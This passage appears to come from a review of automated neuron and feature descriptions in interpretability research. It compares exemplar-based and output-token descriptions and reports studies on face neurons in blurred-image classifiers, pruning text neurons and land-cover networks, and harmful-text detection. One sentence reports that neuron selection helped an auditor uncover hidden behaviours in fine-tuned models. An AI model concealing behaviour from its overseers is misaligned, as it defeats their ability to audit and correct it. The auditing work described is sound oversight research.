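Descriptions from exemplars better predicted what activates a feature, while descriptions from output tokens better predicted its effect. Transluce's explainer scored best on the input test for Llama neurons, partly because its descriptions were chosen from many candidates, but it also did worse than the output-based methods on the output test. Training an explainer on exemplars evidently doesn't supply the missing information about a feature's effect.

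Combining exemplars with output tokens worked best overall. When GPT-4o-mini received both for the Gemma features, the input score rose from about 57 to 67 per cent, and the output score also improved. For Llama neurons, adding output tokens raised the input score only slightly, to about 87 per cent. Predicting a single neuron's effect remained difficult, and output scores reached only 45 to 50 per cent for neurons and for SAE features from the same kind of layer. Those layers change the residual stream gradually, so amplifying one unit may not alter the text much.

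Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried to make the combined descriptions easier to read by having a language model merge them into one summary. These summaries scored worse on both tests than descriptions placed side by side.

### How often the two sides differ

To find out how much a reader gains from having both descriptions, the researchers compared them by hand for 100 Gemma SAE features.

| Relation between the input and output descriptions | Share |
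|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature is active on sentences about business and competition and promotes words to do with war. Together, these two descriptions suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the shares may be different for features in general.

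Output tokens can also help find text that activates features with no exemplars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output tokens and descriptions of 1,850 Gemma features that had never been active on the texts in Neuronpedia. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of the others. Most successes came from a prompt containing one output token after the marker that opens a text, while sentences written from the descriptions accounted for 12 per cent of successes. Because each feature was tested with up to 1,600 prompts, some may have worked by luck. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens would show how much the output tokens helped.

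Reading output tokens also has limits. VocabProj works poorly in early layers, where a neuron mostly affects later neurons rather than the next word directly. Neither method can easily describe a feature that isn't tied to particular words, such as one that tracks position in the text. Features with similar token lists can also have different roles. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike from the standard information about each. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they altered its strength. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue, judging by their output tokens, but the exemplars of one weren't specifically blue.

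### Finding faces in a blurred dataset

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether blurring the faces in a training set stops image classifiers from learning to recognise faces. They described the same selection of neurons in 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces and in their counterparts trained on the original pictures. They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the exemplars of every matching neuron.

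The ordinary classifiers had 213 neurons that responded to faces, and the classifiers trained on blurred pictures had 142, a third fewer. Some of those 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on the blurring for privacy.

Because people checked every match, false descriptions are unlikely to have inflated these counts. But the checkers would not have seen a face neuron that MILAN described as "athletes", so both counts are minimums. The comparison therefore depends on MILAN missing about the same share of face neurons in both kinds of classifier.

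### Removing 13 text neurons

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on ten kinds of object, with 1,000 pictures of each. Half of the pictures had the correct class name written in the corner, so the network could learn to read the answer instead of recognising the object. The test pictures had random, usually wrong, names written on them, and the network classified 58.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent of pictures without the misleading text.

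MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these neurons by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, then deleted them one at a time, starting with the least important. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost.

The choice of 13 relied on pictures with misleading text, which someone repairing a real classifier might not have. Without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points instead of 4.9. The test set had only 1,000 pictures, so these gains amount to 31 and 49 more correct answers.

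The experiment has a good control, though. When the researchers ranked all the neurons the same way without using the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point, so most of the improvement came from knowing which neurons responded to text.

They also used the wording of descriptions to study which neurons matter to a classifier. Removing neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones. Removing neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. This analysis needs full phrases, because a single-word label has no grammar. However, neurons described with adjectives were most common in early layers, where damage affects all later layers, so their position may explain part of the result.

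### Pruning a land-cover network

Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect to look for neurons that a network doesn't need. The network, Tile2Vec, turns aerial photographs into lists of numbers, which a separate classifier uses to identify 27 kinds of land cover. They grouped neurons with similar descriptions and removed those that didn't resemble any other neuron, assuming that such neurons are hard to interpret. They then retrained the classifier on the remaining neurons. Its accuracy before pruning was 71.63 per cent.

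| Layer | Neurons removed | Accuracy, chosen by description | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.07% | 69.30% |
| 2 | 50% | 71.54% | 68.96% |
| 3 | 27% | 71.75% | 70.13% |
| 4 | 59% | 72.04% | 69.95% |
| 5 | 56% | 71.76% | 70.99% |

Using descriptions was better in every layer, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Bai and colleagues call the difference "fairly minor" and attribute this to retraining, which lets the classifier make up for lost neurons. Removing more than half of the neurons at random from the fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two points. The network had more neurons than it needed, so the task was a weak test of the descriptions.

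An unusual description also may not mean that a neuron is uninterpretable. If only one neuron detected orchards, its description would be unusual but its function would be clear. The small losses in accuracy suggest that few of the removed neurons were indispensable, but overall accuracy could change little even if the model became much worse at recognising a rare type of land cover, since one class makes up about 35 per cent of the data.

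### Detecting harmful text

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using individual neurons in language models with public weights to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate each one most, its automated description, and a readout of what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

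Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful when no labelled examples of the harm are available. Adding the chosen neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Choosing neurons this way also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

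These results support combining information about inputs and outputs, because a detector must fire on the right text and a neuron used for steering must have the right effect. It is unclear how much the written descriptions contributed, since the agent could also read the passages and the output readouts. Repeating the selection without the descriptions would measure their contribution.

Hernandez and colleagues used only MILAN to find the face and text neurons, and Bai and colleagues used only Describe-and-Dissect on the land-cover network, so neither project compares trained and training-free descriptions on the same task. The MAIA researchers' test with four dog breeds did make this comparison, but on only one classifier. The text-neuron experiment would be worth repeating with several explainers because it has a clear measure of success and already includes a control that uses no descriptions.
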